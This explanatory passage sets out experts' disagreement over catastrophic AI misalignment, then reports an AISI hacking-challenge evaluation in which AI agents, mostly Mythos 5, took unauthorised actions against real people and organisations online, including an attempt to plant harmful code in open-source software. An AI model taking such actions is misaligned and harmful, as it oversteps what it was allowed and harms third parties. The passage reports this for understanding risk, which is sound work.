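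Experts disagree about the likelihood of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a speculative risk. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took instructions too literally would fail early. Amodei rejects the idea that disaster is inevitable, but thinks unpredictable models could develop destructive behaviour that testing misses. He also notes that models pick up humanlike motives from their training text. They might therefore acquire some human restraint as well as human cruelty.

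AI systems have already attacked real targets without being told to. AISI gave several models the same hacking challenge 122 times, according to a report discussed by Schneier. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its anti-hacking filters switched off, took the other two. The most serious action was an attempt to plant harmful code in open-source software.
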